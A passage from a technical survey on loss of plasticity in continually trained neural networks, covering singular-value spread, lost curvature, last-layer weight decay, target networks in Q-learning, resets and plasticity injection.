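For inputs of average length 1 and m = 0.1, smallest singular values of 0.01 give a delay of at least 1.1 units of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Values of 0.001 give a delay of at least 1.9. Each tenfold increase in the condition number therefore adds a constant amount to this minimum delay. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, Kastner and colleagues found that condition numbers grew roughly exponentially during training, so the minimum delay would grow about linearly. Each of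 their tasks on that stream lasted only 40 gradient steps, so even a modest delay would take up a significant share of the training time.

The theorem doesn't imply any delay when classes only swap names. The network can solve the new task by reordering the rows of W₂, which leaves ‖W₂P‖, and therefore M, unchanged. The old weights are already large enough in every hidden direction that the new task needs. Unequal singular values should matter much more for targets that need new features.

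The condition numbers grew in every layer except the final classification layer, and Kastner and colleagues saw the same pattern across network types and tasks. So the error reaches the top hidden layer without much distortion and weakens further down. The last layer may still adapt slowly, because its speed depends on how ill-conditioned its input features are, not on its own singular values. Hidden layers that stretch some directions far more than others are likely to make those features ill-conditioned.

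To test whether unequal singular values slow learning by themselves, they trained networks on MNIST that started with d singular values per matrix set to 1 and the rest near 0.00001. They rescaled the matrices to the same overall size. Networks with fewer large values needed more steps to fit the training images. Their remedy, SingularClip, raises singular values below 1/c to 1/c and lowers those above c to c. With c = 2, the layer with values 2 and 0.02 would get 2 and 0.5, cutting its condition number from 100 to 4. They prove that this is the smallest change to the matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences, that puts all its singular values between 1/c and c.

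SingularClip, applied once per task, outperformed six alternatives on five streams of tasks. The alternatives included resets, NaP and a penalty on the largest singular value. Raising only the small singular values barely helped, because the weights kept growing. Lowering only the large ones helped a lot, but less than doing both. On simulated control tasks in reinforcement learning, SingularClip beat periodic resets whether the agent made one, four or eight gradient steps per environment step, but with one gradient step, an agent with neither remedy outperformed agents with either.

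### Lost curvature

A more general way to describe these problems is through the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights, and an eigenvalue near zero corresponds to a direction in which the loss hardly curves. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the eigenvalues at the start of new tasks on Continual ImageNet. Many were clearly above zero at task 50, but only a few were by task 300.

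They analyse a simplified network that is linear in its weights. Let r be the vector of errors on all outputs, J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and G = JJᵀ. With a squared-error loss and learning rate α, each step gives

r ← (I − αG) r

This equation is like the one for a last layer on fixed features, but it covers all the trained weights. The error along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks to a fraction γ or less within K steps only if λ is at least about −ln γ/(αK). With 500 steps, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.46. Prakash and colleagues count the directions above the threshold, and argue that a network fails once too few remain. Their formal result guarantees only that at least a fraction γ of the error along directions below the threshold survives, which is weak because γ was 0.001 in their experiments. Their measurements are better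 evidence. In the simplified network, training accuracy on MNIST with shuffled pixels rose and fell with the count, and on Continual ImageNet, tasks that started with a larger number of curved directions ended with higher test accuracy.

Training seems to worsen the curvature of the loss more than arbitrary movement of the weights would. In their 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained on a changing objective with a copy whose weights took random steps of the same length. The largest curvature eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained network. Large eigenvalues limit the step size, as they do when only the last layer is trained, on fixed features.

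Every layer, including the last, contributes to the Hessian. In a common approximation, each layer's block combines the average products of its inputs with the average products of its gradients. The last layer's inputs are the features, so it also loses curvature when the features vary in few directions.

Whether this harms a network with good features depends on which directions remain. Few remain after neural collapse, but if the classes are then renamed, the new error lies within them. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a network can still learn if the new error lines up with the fast directions, but none of their four test problems involves renaming classes.

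The proposed remedy, L2-ER, combines a penalty on large weights with a term that encourages variation in the features across many directions. It was the only method tested that kept plasticity on all four problems. The variation term alone failed on all four, and the weight penalty alone failed on Continual ImageNet.

### Targets with a large average

One mechanism directly slows the last layer. In reinforcement learning, values often rise as an agent improves. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.99 should predict about 100 everywhere. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss*, Lyle and colleagues imitated this by training networks on random targets plus a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32, then on new random targets. The larger the first constant, the worse the network fitted the new targets, whether or not the new targets had the same constant. The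 first-stage targets were fixed, so the damage came from their average, not from any change during that stage. Large targets that averaged zero did not cause it.

The last layer's bias could have supplied the targets' constant offset, but it barely grew. Instead, the networks developed features with a large component along one direction that was nearly the same for every input. With targets averaging 100, the largest singular value of the feature matrix was around 10⁸, compared with 10³ for targets averaging zero.

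Suppose one feature equals 100 on every input. Its average squared size is 10,000, so plain gradient descent becomes unstable at a step size above 0.0002. At half that step size, an error in the last-layer weight of a useful feature with an average squared size of 1 takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The last layer therefore learns to use the useful feature slowly, even if that feature is exactly right for the new target.

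Layer normalisation reduced this problem but did not remove it. Turning the regression into a classification over a grid of possible values worked better. A target of 3.7, for example, becomes a probability of 30% on 3 and 70% on 4, and the network no longer needs a large output to represent a large number. In a simple reinforcement learning task with a discount factor of 0.99, the classification approach appeared to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

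### Why no single remedy is enough

Lyle and colleagues call these mechanisms independent, meaning that removing one does not rule out another. Leaky ReLU keeps units from dying, but they can still become linear. Layer normalisation keeps pre-activations in range, but the weights below it can grow until updates have almost no effect. Limiting the size of the weights doesn't stop their singular values from spreading. This helps explain why dead units, weight size and similar quantities predict plasticity poorly when measured one at a time.

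They therefore tested remedies for each mechanism separately, then combined the best ones. Layer normalisation with a small penalty on large weights matched or beat more elaborate combinations on their classification problems. They trained three types of network on a sequence of 20 CIFAR-10 tasks, each changing the inputs or labels of some or all of the data, and accuracy tended to rise over the sequence. In a longer test, fully connected networks still memorised new random labels almost perfectly after 200 relabellings.

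The weight penalty used with layer normalisation slows learning on each task. It interfered with learning in Atari agents, so Lyle and colleagues used layer normalisation alone there and saw modest gains. Prakash and colleagues found that the combination failed on shuffled MNIST pixels. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that networks with only layer normalisation were 17 points behind fresh networks on Continual ImageNet and 10.5 points behind on shuffled pixels, even with a tuned learning rate.

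The type of label change also affects what a remedy has to achieve. Lyle and colleagues varied network depth without retuning anything else. When classes swapped labels, deeper networks did better, up to 12 layers. With random labels, deeper networks struggled from the first task and lost plasticity faster.

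## Does the last layer adapt as readily as the forgetting account assumes?

The forgetting account assumes, as Elsayed and Mahmood write, that after a label permutation a network "can simply change the weights of the last layer". A suitable last layer exists, but gradient descent may not find it quickly, and the features may be lost before it does.

In *Learning to Forget* (April 2026), Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber tested how much of the decline in performance comes from the last layer. They ran the label-permuted EMNIST stream for 5 million steps, five times as long as Elsayed and Mahmood had, with the same layer sizes. They tuned each method separately and averaged its online accuracy over the whole run.

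### Decay on the last layer alone

Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − λ at every step, and all layers usually share the same decay rate λ. Ramesh and colleagues also tried decay on the last layer alone. They tested a fixed rate and FADE, a method that learns a separate rate for each last-layer weight. In a second version of the stream, 24 of the 47 classes kept their labels throughout.

| Method | Accuracy when all 47 classes change | Accuracy when 23 of 47 classes change |
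|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.9% | 44.8% |
| SGD | 25.8% | 73.5% |
| SGD with decay on all layers | 33.5% | 69.4% |
| AdamW (Adam with decay on all layers) | 37.2% | 54.1% |
| SGD with weight clipping | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Adam with FADE on the last layer | 75.0% | 80.8% |
| SGD with fixed decay of 0.001 on the last layer | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| SGD with FADE on the last layer | 80.7% | 84.1% |

Guessing would score about 2%. A learner with perfect features that needed one example to learn each class's new label would get about 47 of the 2,500 images in a task wrong, scoring about 98%.

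Accuracy is three times higher with fixed decay on the last layer than with plain SGD, even though the hidden layers still train by plain SGD, without decay, resets or protection for useful weights. Most of what held plain SGD back must therefore have come from the last layer, either directly or through the gradients that pass through it to the layers below.

However, the decay rate matters a great deal. The second column of the next table gives the share of a last-layer weight that would remain after one 2,500-step task if no gradient rebuilt it.

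| Fixed decay rate on the last layer | Share of a weight left after one task | Accuracy when all classes change | Accuracy when 23 of 47 classes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 0% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 8% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.0001 | 78% | 77.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.00001 | 98% | 53.1% | 78.3% |

At a decay rate of 0.01, the last layer retains about the last 100 steps, or two examples per class, so it loses the current labels along with the old ones. At 0.00001 it loses almost nothing. The best rate is ten times lower when half the classes keep their labels, as one would expect if decay helps by removing old labels and hurts by weakening current ones.

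Clearing out old labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy is still 77.9% at a decay rate of 0.0001, which removes only about a fifth of each weight during a task. Decay also keeps the last layer's weights from growing over hundreds of tasks, and limiting weight growth is a common remedy for loss of plasticity. The experiment does not separate this effect from the clearing of old labels.

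In the stream with stable classes, plain SGD reached 73.5% overall. If the 47 classes are equally common, it must have got at least 46% of the changing classes right, even if it classified the stable ones perfectly. When every class changed, it got only 25.8%. The changing classes were evidently easier to learn when the others stayed the same, perhaps because the stable outputs kept the shared features from changing as much. Ramesh and colleagues did not retune the methods for this version, so the order of the weaker methods in that column means little.

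### How FADE sets its decay rates

FADE stands for Forgetting through Adaptive Decay. For a linear predictor with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and error δ (the target minus the prediction), each step makes the following updates in order:

γᵢ ← γᵢ + θ δ xᵢ gᵢ, and λᵢ = exp(γᵢ)

gᵢ ← gᵢ [1 − λᵢ − α xᵢ²]⁺ − λᵢ wᵢ

wᵢ ← (1 − λᵢ) wᵢ + α δ xᵢ

Here α is the step size and θ sets how fast the decay rates change. The exponential keeps every rate positive, and [·]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The quantity gᵢ estimates how much wᵢ would change if γᵢ were slightly larger. It is usually negative for a positive weight, because more decay makes the weight smaller.

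In an invented example, a weight is 2, its g is −0.5 and its input is 1. If the prediction is too high by 0.4, δ = −0.4 and δxg = 0.2. With θ = 0.1, γ rises by 0.02 and the decay rate rises by about 2%, because a smaller weight would have reduced the error. If the prediction is too low by 0.4, the rate falls by about 2%. For classification, the error for a class with predicted probability p is 1 − p if the class is correct and −p otherwise. The term αxᵢ² is also multiplied by p(1 − p).

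The derivation assumes that the output is linear in the weights, which holds for the last layer but not for the layers below. When Ramesh and colleagues applied the same rule to every layer, accuracy on label-permuted EMNIST was 53.5%. They attribute this to the linear approximation, but it could also be that hidden weights hold features that should not decay. The result is consistent with both explanations.

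A linear layer can lag far behind a fast-changing target even when its inputs are ideal. This was tested on a linear problem with no hidden layers, and so no features to forget. The target was a weighted sum of 20 random inputs, of which only five mattered, with weights of 1 or −1. Every 20 steps, one of those five weights changed sign. Always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 5. Without noise in the targets, SGD had an error of 3.63, SGD with fixed decay 2.73 and FADE 1.65. An older method that adapts each weight's step size did slightly better than FADE, at 1.49, and combining the two reduced the error to 1.25.

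A last layer on fixed features may adapt slowly, but there is little reason to expect that lag to grow over time. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) cites earlier evidence that linear predictors can keep learning without losing plasticity, and extends this to deep linear networks with theory and experiments. In a network, however, the features change during training.

Ramesh and colleagues' third problem has hidden layers but keeps the ideal features constant. A "teacher" network with 256 hidden units computes 20 outputs from random inputs, and a "student" network of the same size learns to match them. Only the teacher's last layer changes. The weights for seven outputs each randomly keep or flip their sign every 500 steps, those for another seven do so every 7,500 steps, and those for the remaining six never change.

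Adapting to random sign flips is harder than adapting to renamed classes, because the new outputs are generally not combinations of the old ones. A student whose features suit only the current outputs will therefore need new features after the change. If the student learns all the teacher's features, its last layer can adapt to every later change.

Over the last 500,000 of 2 million steps, SGD had an average squared error of 0.0168 and AdamW 0.0138. Fixed decay on the last layer reached 0.0099 at its best rate, and FADE reached 0.0073. FADE raised the decay rates for the fast-changing outputs and lowered them for the stable ones, and the error fell for all three groups. Its advantage was larger when the starting decay rate was poor. At a rate of 0.1, fixed decay had an error of 0.0360, while FADE started from the same rate and reached 0.0125.

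### How an outdated last layer can damage good features

The gradient that reaches the features explains why the last layer's memory could affect the layers below. Write the features of one image as a row vector φ and give W one column w per class, so the scores are z = φW. Let p be the predicted probabilities and y′ the new label, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to z is p − y′, and the chain rule gives

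∂L/∂φ = (p − y′)Wᵀ

A gradient step moves the features towards the last layer's weight column for the new label and away from the columns for the classes that the network wrongly predicts. Just after the labels are permuted, all these columns still encode the old labels.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the columns for classes a and b are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and an image with the old label a has the features (3, 0). The scores are 6 and 0, so p is about (0.9975, 0.0025). If the new label is b, the gradient on the features is about (2, −2), and a step of size 0.5 moves them to about (2, 1). A second step moves them to about (1.1, 1.9), where the network predicts b.

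An image from the other class, now labelled a, starts at (0, 3) and moves equally far in the opposite direction. After two steps, the distance between the two classes has shrunk from 4.2 to 1.1, although the original features were ideal for the new task and swapping two columns of W would have solved it.

In real training, by contrast, the features move only through weights that many images share, and W changes at the same time. In the example, the same step applied to W alone would make the network predict b. The damage thus depends on how quickly the last layer adapts relative to how quickly the features change, and the last layer is more likely to adapt too slowly when there are many classes or the features are ill-conditioned.

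If W is zero, the gradient on the features is also zero, so the first step changes only the last layer. In the example, that step gives the new label a probability of about 99%, and the next step moves the features by less than 0.01. Shrinking the old W to a tenth of its size has a similar but weaker effect, reducing the first gradient on the features about fifteenfold. Decay on the last layer may protect features in this way even if the hidden weights are not decayed.

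*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for networks that learn new classes. The cross-entropy loss suppresses an old class's features in proportion to that class's predicted probability, so further suppression becomes negligible once the network confidently predicts the new classes. Most of the harm should therefore occur while the last layer is still wrong.

Work on pretrained networks supports the same mechanism when the last layer is random instead of outdated. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves, for a simplified model with perfect pretrained features, that training the whole network from a random last layer leaves errors on inputs unlike the training data. Fitting the last layer first, on frozen features, avoids this. But a last layer that already fits stops the features from improving. *How to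 prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) gives an example in which fitting the last layer only partly before training everything worked best.

The last layer can also pass too little of the error to the layers below. Suppose the columns for two other classes are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). An error that sent (2, −2) to the features in the earlier example now sends (0, −0.1), so the layers below barely learn to tell these classes apart. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much error the last layer passes on in language models as the average of ‖gWᵀ‖²/‖g‖², where g is the error at the output.

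Ren and colleagues trained models on about 100 million tokens (word fragments) of biomedical text. The ratio fell for unrelated tasks such as maths problems and programming, and the models learned those tasks more and more slowly. Putting the original last layer back before the new task recovered much of the lost learning speed, while resetting the last four layers recovered only a little more. They conclude that the last layer is an important cause of lost plasticity but not the only one. The inputs changed as well as the targets, so this is only indirect evidence about shifting targets.

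Loss of plasticity can occur without an outdated last layer, since accuracy on Continual ImageNet fell even when the last layer was reset to zero at the start of every task. Those tasks bring new classes, however, and may need new features.

### Clipping and resetting the last layer

Weight clipping, the best earlier method on label-permuted EMNIST, may work partly because of its effect on the last layer. Elsayed and colleagues (2024) keep every weight between −κs and κs, where κ is a constant and s is the bound on the layer's random initial weights. For a layer with n inputs, s = 1/√n, so the last layer, which has 150 inputs, has s ≈ 0.08. Ramesh and colleagues tried values of κ up to 5, so no last-layer weight could exceed about 0.41 in magnitude, which limits the size of W in the gradient above.

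Elsayed and colleagues attribute clipping's success to the fact that it doesn't pull weights towards a fixed point. But pulling the last layer's weights towards zero helped, and fixed decay on that layer beat clipping on all layers by 19 points. Because clipping was applied to the whole network, we can't tell how much of its benefit came from the last layer.

Repeatedly resetting weights is a stronger intervention than decaying them. In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one set of classes, repeatedly re-randomizing the last-layer weights of the class they were about to train on. To test the features on unseen classes, they froze all the layers below the last, attached a new last layer, and trained it on a few images per class, one class after another.

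On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the resets raised final accuracy from 42.0% to 56.4% after ordinary training and from 42.2% to 67.6% after meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new classes quickly. On mini-ImageNet, they raised it only from 6.3% to 7.3% after ordinary training, but from 22.0% to 30.2% with a schedule that alternated between single classes and mixed batches.

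How well a last layer learns therefore depends on how the features were learned, even when both networks saw the same classes. Frati and colleagues suggest that each reset trains the earlier layers to work with a last layer that starts from random weights. This complicates the claim that a random last layer distorts features, since a network reset many times may learn features that withstand the disruption. But no image changed its label in these experiments, so they do not show that resets help when targets shift. In small reinforcement learning problems, Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation sometimes preserved plasticity better than last-layer resets.

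### Did the features survive?

Elsayed and Mahmood, like Ramesh and colleagues, inferred from online accuracy whether the features survived a label permutation, rather than measuring it directly. A linear probe would separate the state of the features from how quickly the last layer adapts. To run one, researchers freeze the network, train a new last layer on its features, and measure the resulting accuracy.

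Probes do show that networks learning a series of new classes often keep features that separate the old classes, even after the last layer stops classifying them accurately. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish shallow forgetting, a drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, from deep forgetting, a drop in a probe's accuracy on that task. They trained image networks on three datasets, replaying a stored sample of old examples during training. A small sample prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a much larger one. Networks that started from pretrained weights showed almost no deep forgetting.

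However, the features are not always intact. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero after later training, and a new last layer on the frozen network brought it back to 41.5%. Probes on earlier layers scored higher, from 66.9% on the first layer down to 46.8% on the fourth. The first layer's score is higher than the network's original accuracy, so a probe can pick up information that the trained network never used. A probe on an untrained network would show how much of the recovered accuracy reflects learning.

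A network that keeps its old features may also have stopped improving them. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured the last layer and the layers below it separately. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the old-task score of a Llama model's last layer fell by 76 to 89 points, while the features changed far less. On one dataset, LoRA's features lost less on old tasks than those of a fully trained model (1.91 against 3.71 points), but improved less than half as much on new ones. Across the models and methods tested, those that kept more of the old features tended to gain less on new tasks.

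### Too much memory or too little?

The EMNIST results support the forgetting account's claim that the old features are worth keeping and the last layer can be relearned. They fit less well with its claim that plain SGD inevitably overwrites useful features, because decay on the last layer would not have fixed that problem, yet accuracy tripled. The fault visible in these results is that the last layer retains too much of what it learned from earlier targets.

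The two descriptions are compatible if an outdated last layer causes the features to be overwritten. This would also weaken the earlier argument that an outdated last layer lowers accuracy by about the same amount after every change. If the last layer's weights grow from task to task, the features receive larger wrong gradients with each permutation, and accuracy can fall steadily.

The success of UPGD, Elsayed and Mahmood's rule for protecting useful weights, can be reinterpreted in a similar way. UPGD slows updates to useful weights but can apply almost the full update to weights that make the current predictions worse. After a permutation, many last-layer weights do make them worse, so UPGD may help partly by making the network forget old labels faster. Ramesh and colleagues did not include UPGD in their comparison, and Elsayed and Mahmood did not try decay on the last layer alone.

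It is uncertain how far these results carry over, because the networks had one or two small hidden layers and EMNIST was the only image dataset. Fixed decay worked well only after tuning, with accuracy ranging from 53% to 80% under SGD and from 27% to 75% under Adam, depending on the rate. Ramesh and colleagues also did not give the last layer its own step size on EMNIST, although adapting step sizes had helped more than adapting decay on the linear problem. Fitting probes at the end of each EMNIST task, with plain SGD and with SGD plus last-layer decay, would show whether the decay preserves the features or only lets the last layer adapt sooner.

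## Which account fits the moving targets of value learning?

When an agent learns a single game, its targets move even though the task stays the same, because it computes them from its own predictions and its policy keeps changing. Forgetting and loss of plasticity can each hold such an agent back. So can divergence of the targets from the correct values, a problem that ordinary supervised learning doesn't have.

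### Every refresh sets a new regression problem

Most value-learning agents make their targets change less often by computing them from a target network, a frozen copy of the online network being trained. Every K steps, the agent refreshes this copy with the online weights. Between refreshes, the target for each transition stays fixed, so the agent has an ordinary regression problem to solve. Each refresh changes all the targets at once, and the next regression starts from the weights the last one produced.

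Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse this as two nested loops. In the outer loop, each refresh applies the Bellman operator, which turns a value function into the average targets it generates. In the inner loop, K gradient steps approximate the result. Let Eₙ be the largest error in the values at the nth refresh, and ηₙ the error that the following regression leaves. On average,

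Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

If every regression leaves an error of η, the bound settles at η/(1 − γ), which is 100η for γ = 0.99. Rough regressions are good enough early on, when Eₙ is large, but later they limit how far the error can fall. Weissmann and colleagues therefore recommend lengthening K geometrically during training. In their tests on a grid world and the game Lunar Lander, very frequent refreshes sometimes prevented learning altogether. With medium periods, learning was fast but levelled off, and with long periods it was slow but succeeded.

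Their proof covers Q-learning with a table, which stores a separate value for every state and action. A table has no shared weights through which one update could undo another, and no features to lose. Learning can still stall if K stays fixed, so a plateau alone is not evidence for either account.

Whether a network can follow its targets by changing only its last layer depends largely on how the targets change at each refresh. In a corridor of ten squares with a reward of 1 for stepping out of the last one, γ = 0.9, and all values starting at zero, the first targets are 1 for the last square and 0 for the other nine. After the next refresh the ninth square has a target of 0.9, and one refresh later the eighth has 0.81. A network that fitted the first targets by giving the first nine squares identical features can't fit the new ones by changing only its last layer, because it now has to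 distinguish the ninth square from the eight before it. If the game instead gave a reward of 1 at every step and never ended, all the targets would rise together, from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71, and the network could follow them by changing only the last layer's bias.

### Forgetting within a single game

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent can forget one part of a game while it learns another. This is forgetting in the original sense, the loss of old answers. The agent still needs those answers, because it has to get through the early rooms of a game to reach the later ones.

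Their main test, the Memento experiment, began with Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards. They used Rainbow, an improved version of the standard deep Q-learning agent DQN, with a bonus for exploring. It quickly scored about 6,600 points and then stopped improving. Fedus and colleagues copied its network into a second agent, which started every episode from the position where the first had got stuck and reached scores of up to 14,500. Because the two agents had separate weights, what the second learned about later rooms could not harm the first's play in earlier ones.

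They repeated this across the Atari games, without the exploration bonus. The second agent started from the highest-scoring point of a game in the first agent's stored experience. It improved on the first agent in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. With DQN the median gain was 17%. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long gained about 3%, and doubling the size of its network gained at most 7.4%, so neither extra training nor a larger network explains the result.

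This experiment is informative mainly because the second agent started with a copy of the first agent's weights. Progress by a fresh network would have been ambiguous, because fresh weights remove interference and restore plasticity at the same time. The copy inherits whatever training did to the original, including any dead units or ill-conditioned weights. If the original could no longer learn, the copy should have stayed stuck too, but it learned. Fedus and colleagues also tried random starting weights, which made little difference. The Rainbow copy did somewhat better than its randomly initialised counterpart, and the DQN copy did somewhat worse.

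A severe loss of plasticity is therefore an unlikely cause of most of these plateaus. A partial loss remains possible, because the copy is free to overwrite the early rooms and so has an easier task than the original, which has to fit both parts of the game. The copy also collects all its experience beyond the plateau, where the original spent little time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original had stored at least some experience from the later rooms, which suggests that it had trouble learning from them and not only trouble finding them.

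The small difference between copied and random weights counts against Elsayed and Mahmood's version of the forgetting account, in which old features stay useful and only the last layer has to change. If features from the early rooms had been very useful later, the networks with copied weights should have learned much better than those with random weights. Interference seems to have damaged predictions that the agent still needed for the early rooms, while the agent's features helped little in the later ones.

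Fedus and colleagues also measured interference directly. They split each game into segments by score, trained on one segment, and recorded how the gap between predictions and targets changed in the others. In Pong, training on one segment reduced the gap almost everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased it in all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than training on earlier segments harmed later ones.

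The target network was kept frozen for these measurements, so moving targets can't have caused the damage. The input, however, changes from one segment to the next. A replay buffer, the store of past experience that the agent trains on, should prevent this kind of forgetting by mixing old and new examples, but it did this badly in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent trained almost entirely on the first segment at the start, later mostly on the newest one, and eventually swung back and forth between segments. Rainbow makes this worse by favouring examples with large errors, but a uniformly sampled buffer can also fill up with experience from wherever the agent currently spends its time.

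### Good data and a network that can't use it

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They introduced the term "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning. They used soft actor-critic (SAC) to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. SAC trains one network to choose actions and others, the critics, to estimate their value.

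In one experiment, the agent collected 100 transitions, trained on them for 100,000 updates and then continued as normal. It still had not recovered after almost a million further transitions. In another experiment, an agent made nine updates per environment step instead of the usual one, and performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all of that agent's stored experience to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, and the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

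That second experiment shows that, at least for this agent, the data were good enough but the old network could not learn from them. The collapse of the walking robot in Dohare and colleagues' work left open whether the data or the network caused the decline. Forgetting is a poor explanation because the failing agent had the useful experience in its buffer and kept training on it. Its earlier training had left it less able to learn than a new network, which matches the definition of loss of plasticity.

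Their remedy is to reset part of the network at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They tested it on three agents. The scores below are averages over the middle half of all runs, and the Atari scores are on a different scale from the others.

| Agent and tasks | Part of each network reset | Interval | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
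| SAC, robot control from direct measurements | Whole network | 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per environment step. For SAC at 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled performance. Performance dropped after each reset, but the agent usually recovered within a few thousand steps.

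Resets can work because the agent keeps its buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer periodically, performance suffered badly. An agent with a buffer can use stored experience to relearn what it forgets. Such agents are therefore poorly suited to measuring the harm done by forgetting, and the success of resets in them is weak evidence that resets would help agents that discard their data.

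For Atari, resetting only the last layer worked best. This leaves four of the five layers untouched, so it can do little to repair dead units or badly shaped weights in those layers, except by changing the gradients they receive. A more natural explanation is that the features were worth keeping and the last layer had become a poor starting point, as in the experiments with weight decay on label-permuted EMNIST. For SAC, resetting the whole network worked, probably because features are easy to relearn when the inputs are direct measurements of the robot's state.

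Resetting Adam's running averages made almost no difference, which suggests that outdated averages are not the main cause in these agents. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not overcome the problem either.

### A fresh head that leaves the predictions alone

A reset changes the agent's behaviour abruptly. If its score then rises, the cause may be different exploration rather than better learning. Nikishin and colleagues designed plasticity injection in 2023 to remove that ambiguity.

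The method splits the network into an encoder φ, the first few layers, and a head h, the rest. At some point in training, it freezes the head's weights θ and draws new random weights θ′ for two identical new heads. One of these, with weights θ₁′, trains, and the other, with weights θ₂′, stays frozen. The network's output becomes

h(φ(x); θ) + h(φ(x); θ₁′) − h(φ(x); θ₂′)

At first the two new heads cancel exactly, so every prediction stays the same. The number of trainable weights also stays the same, although the network as a whole gets larger. Write h₀ for the old head's output and h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the new ones. The squared error is then

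(h₀ + h₁ − h₂ − y)² = (h₁ − [h₂ + (y − h₀)])²

The trainable head therefore learns to match its twin's output plus the old head's remaining error. It starts as a fresh network would but only has to learn a correction. When the correct values are large, this avoids the damage that targets with a large average can do.

Nikishin and colleagues used the method to diagnose Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. In most experiments they injected once, after 50 million of 200 million frames, and replaced the last two of the network's five layers. They also varied the injection time to see when learning began to suffer. In Phoenix, where the ordinary agent had stalled, injection doubled the final score. Earlier injections worked sooner, which suggests that the network had lost its plasticity by about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, the agent was still improving, and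 injection made it improve faster towards the end.

In Assault, the agent had also stalled, but injection made no difference. Nikishin and colleagues found that the game changes at around 2,800 points and requires an action that was not useful before, so the agent's problem was exploration. Injection also didn't help in Robotank, where the agent was learning well. These differences between games are the best argument for using injection as a diagnosis, since a general boost from extra weights would probably have appeared in more games.

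Across all 57 games, injection improved the aggregate score by 20% compared with other remedies applied during training. Resets, shrink and perturb, and widening the network made no significant difference to the ordinary agent. The gains from injection were larger at higher learning rates and with more updates per step, and smaller in larger networks.

This interpretation has a weakness. Freezing the old head protects it from being overwritten, which is a classic remedy for forgetting, so injection changes two things at once, much as a fresh network would have done in the Memento experiment. The protection is far from complete, because the encoder keeps changing beneath the frozen head and the new head can still worsen predictions for states the agent rarely visits. A control that adds the new head but lets the old one keep training would show how much the freezing contributes. Nikishin and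 colleagues themselves call loss of plasticity their best interpretation of the results.

### Does a growing buffer explain the loss?

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive the loss of plasticity from the way such agents train. They treat learning as a series of regressions, each starting from the solution of the one before, and identify two ways this start can be worse than a random one.

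The matrix G = JJᵀ from the discussion of lost curvature is known as the neural tangent kernel. In a sufficiently large network with random weights, G has full rank with probability one, so every component of the error can shrink. This guarantee doesn't cover weights left over from an earlier regression, so the rank of G may collapse during reinforcement learning. The evidence that it does is experimental, such as the loss of curvature that Prakash and colleagues measured.

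The other is a shrinking gradient. After k episodes, the newest one makes up a share 1/k of the buffer. At the weights that minimised the previous loss, the old data with their old targets contribute no gradient, so what remains is

gradient = (1/k) × (gradient on the newest episode) + (a term for the movement of the targets)

After 1,000 episodes, a new episode counts for a thousandth of the loss. Wu and colleagues show that the gradient decays by looking only at the last step of an episode, where the second term is zero because no future value enters the target. At every other step, this term is present and has no factor of 1/k. The gradient therefore shrinks because the store of data grows, and moving targets would tend to counteract this.

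It is also doubtful whether this counts as loss of plasticity in the usual sense, because a fresh network trained on the same buffer would give the newest episode the same small weight. The 1/k factor comes from the loss function, and any network that has already fitted most of its data will have a small gradient.

Sample weight decay, the proposed remedy, draws recent transitions more often. It gives each transition a weight of max(w_min, 1 − age/T), where T sets how quickly the weight falls with age and w_min is its lower limit. This raised scores by 13.7% to 30.1% across several agents and sets of tasks. Favouring old transitions instead did worse than uniform sampling on a simulated running humanoid and produced smaller gradients.

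Favouring recent data should make forgetting worse, so these gains suggest that forgetting was not what limited the agents. It helped in Breakout, where Fedus and colleagues had seen strong interference between segments of the game. The two studies used different agents, but together they suggest that training on one part of a game can spoil predictions in another without this interference being the main obstacle to a higher score.

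### Which layers have to follow the targets?

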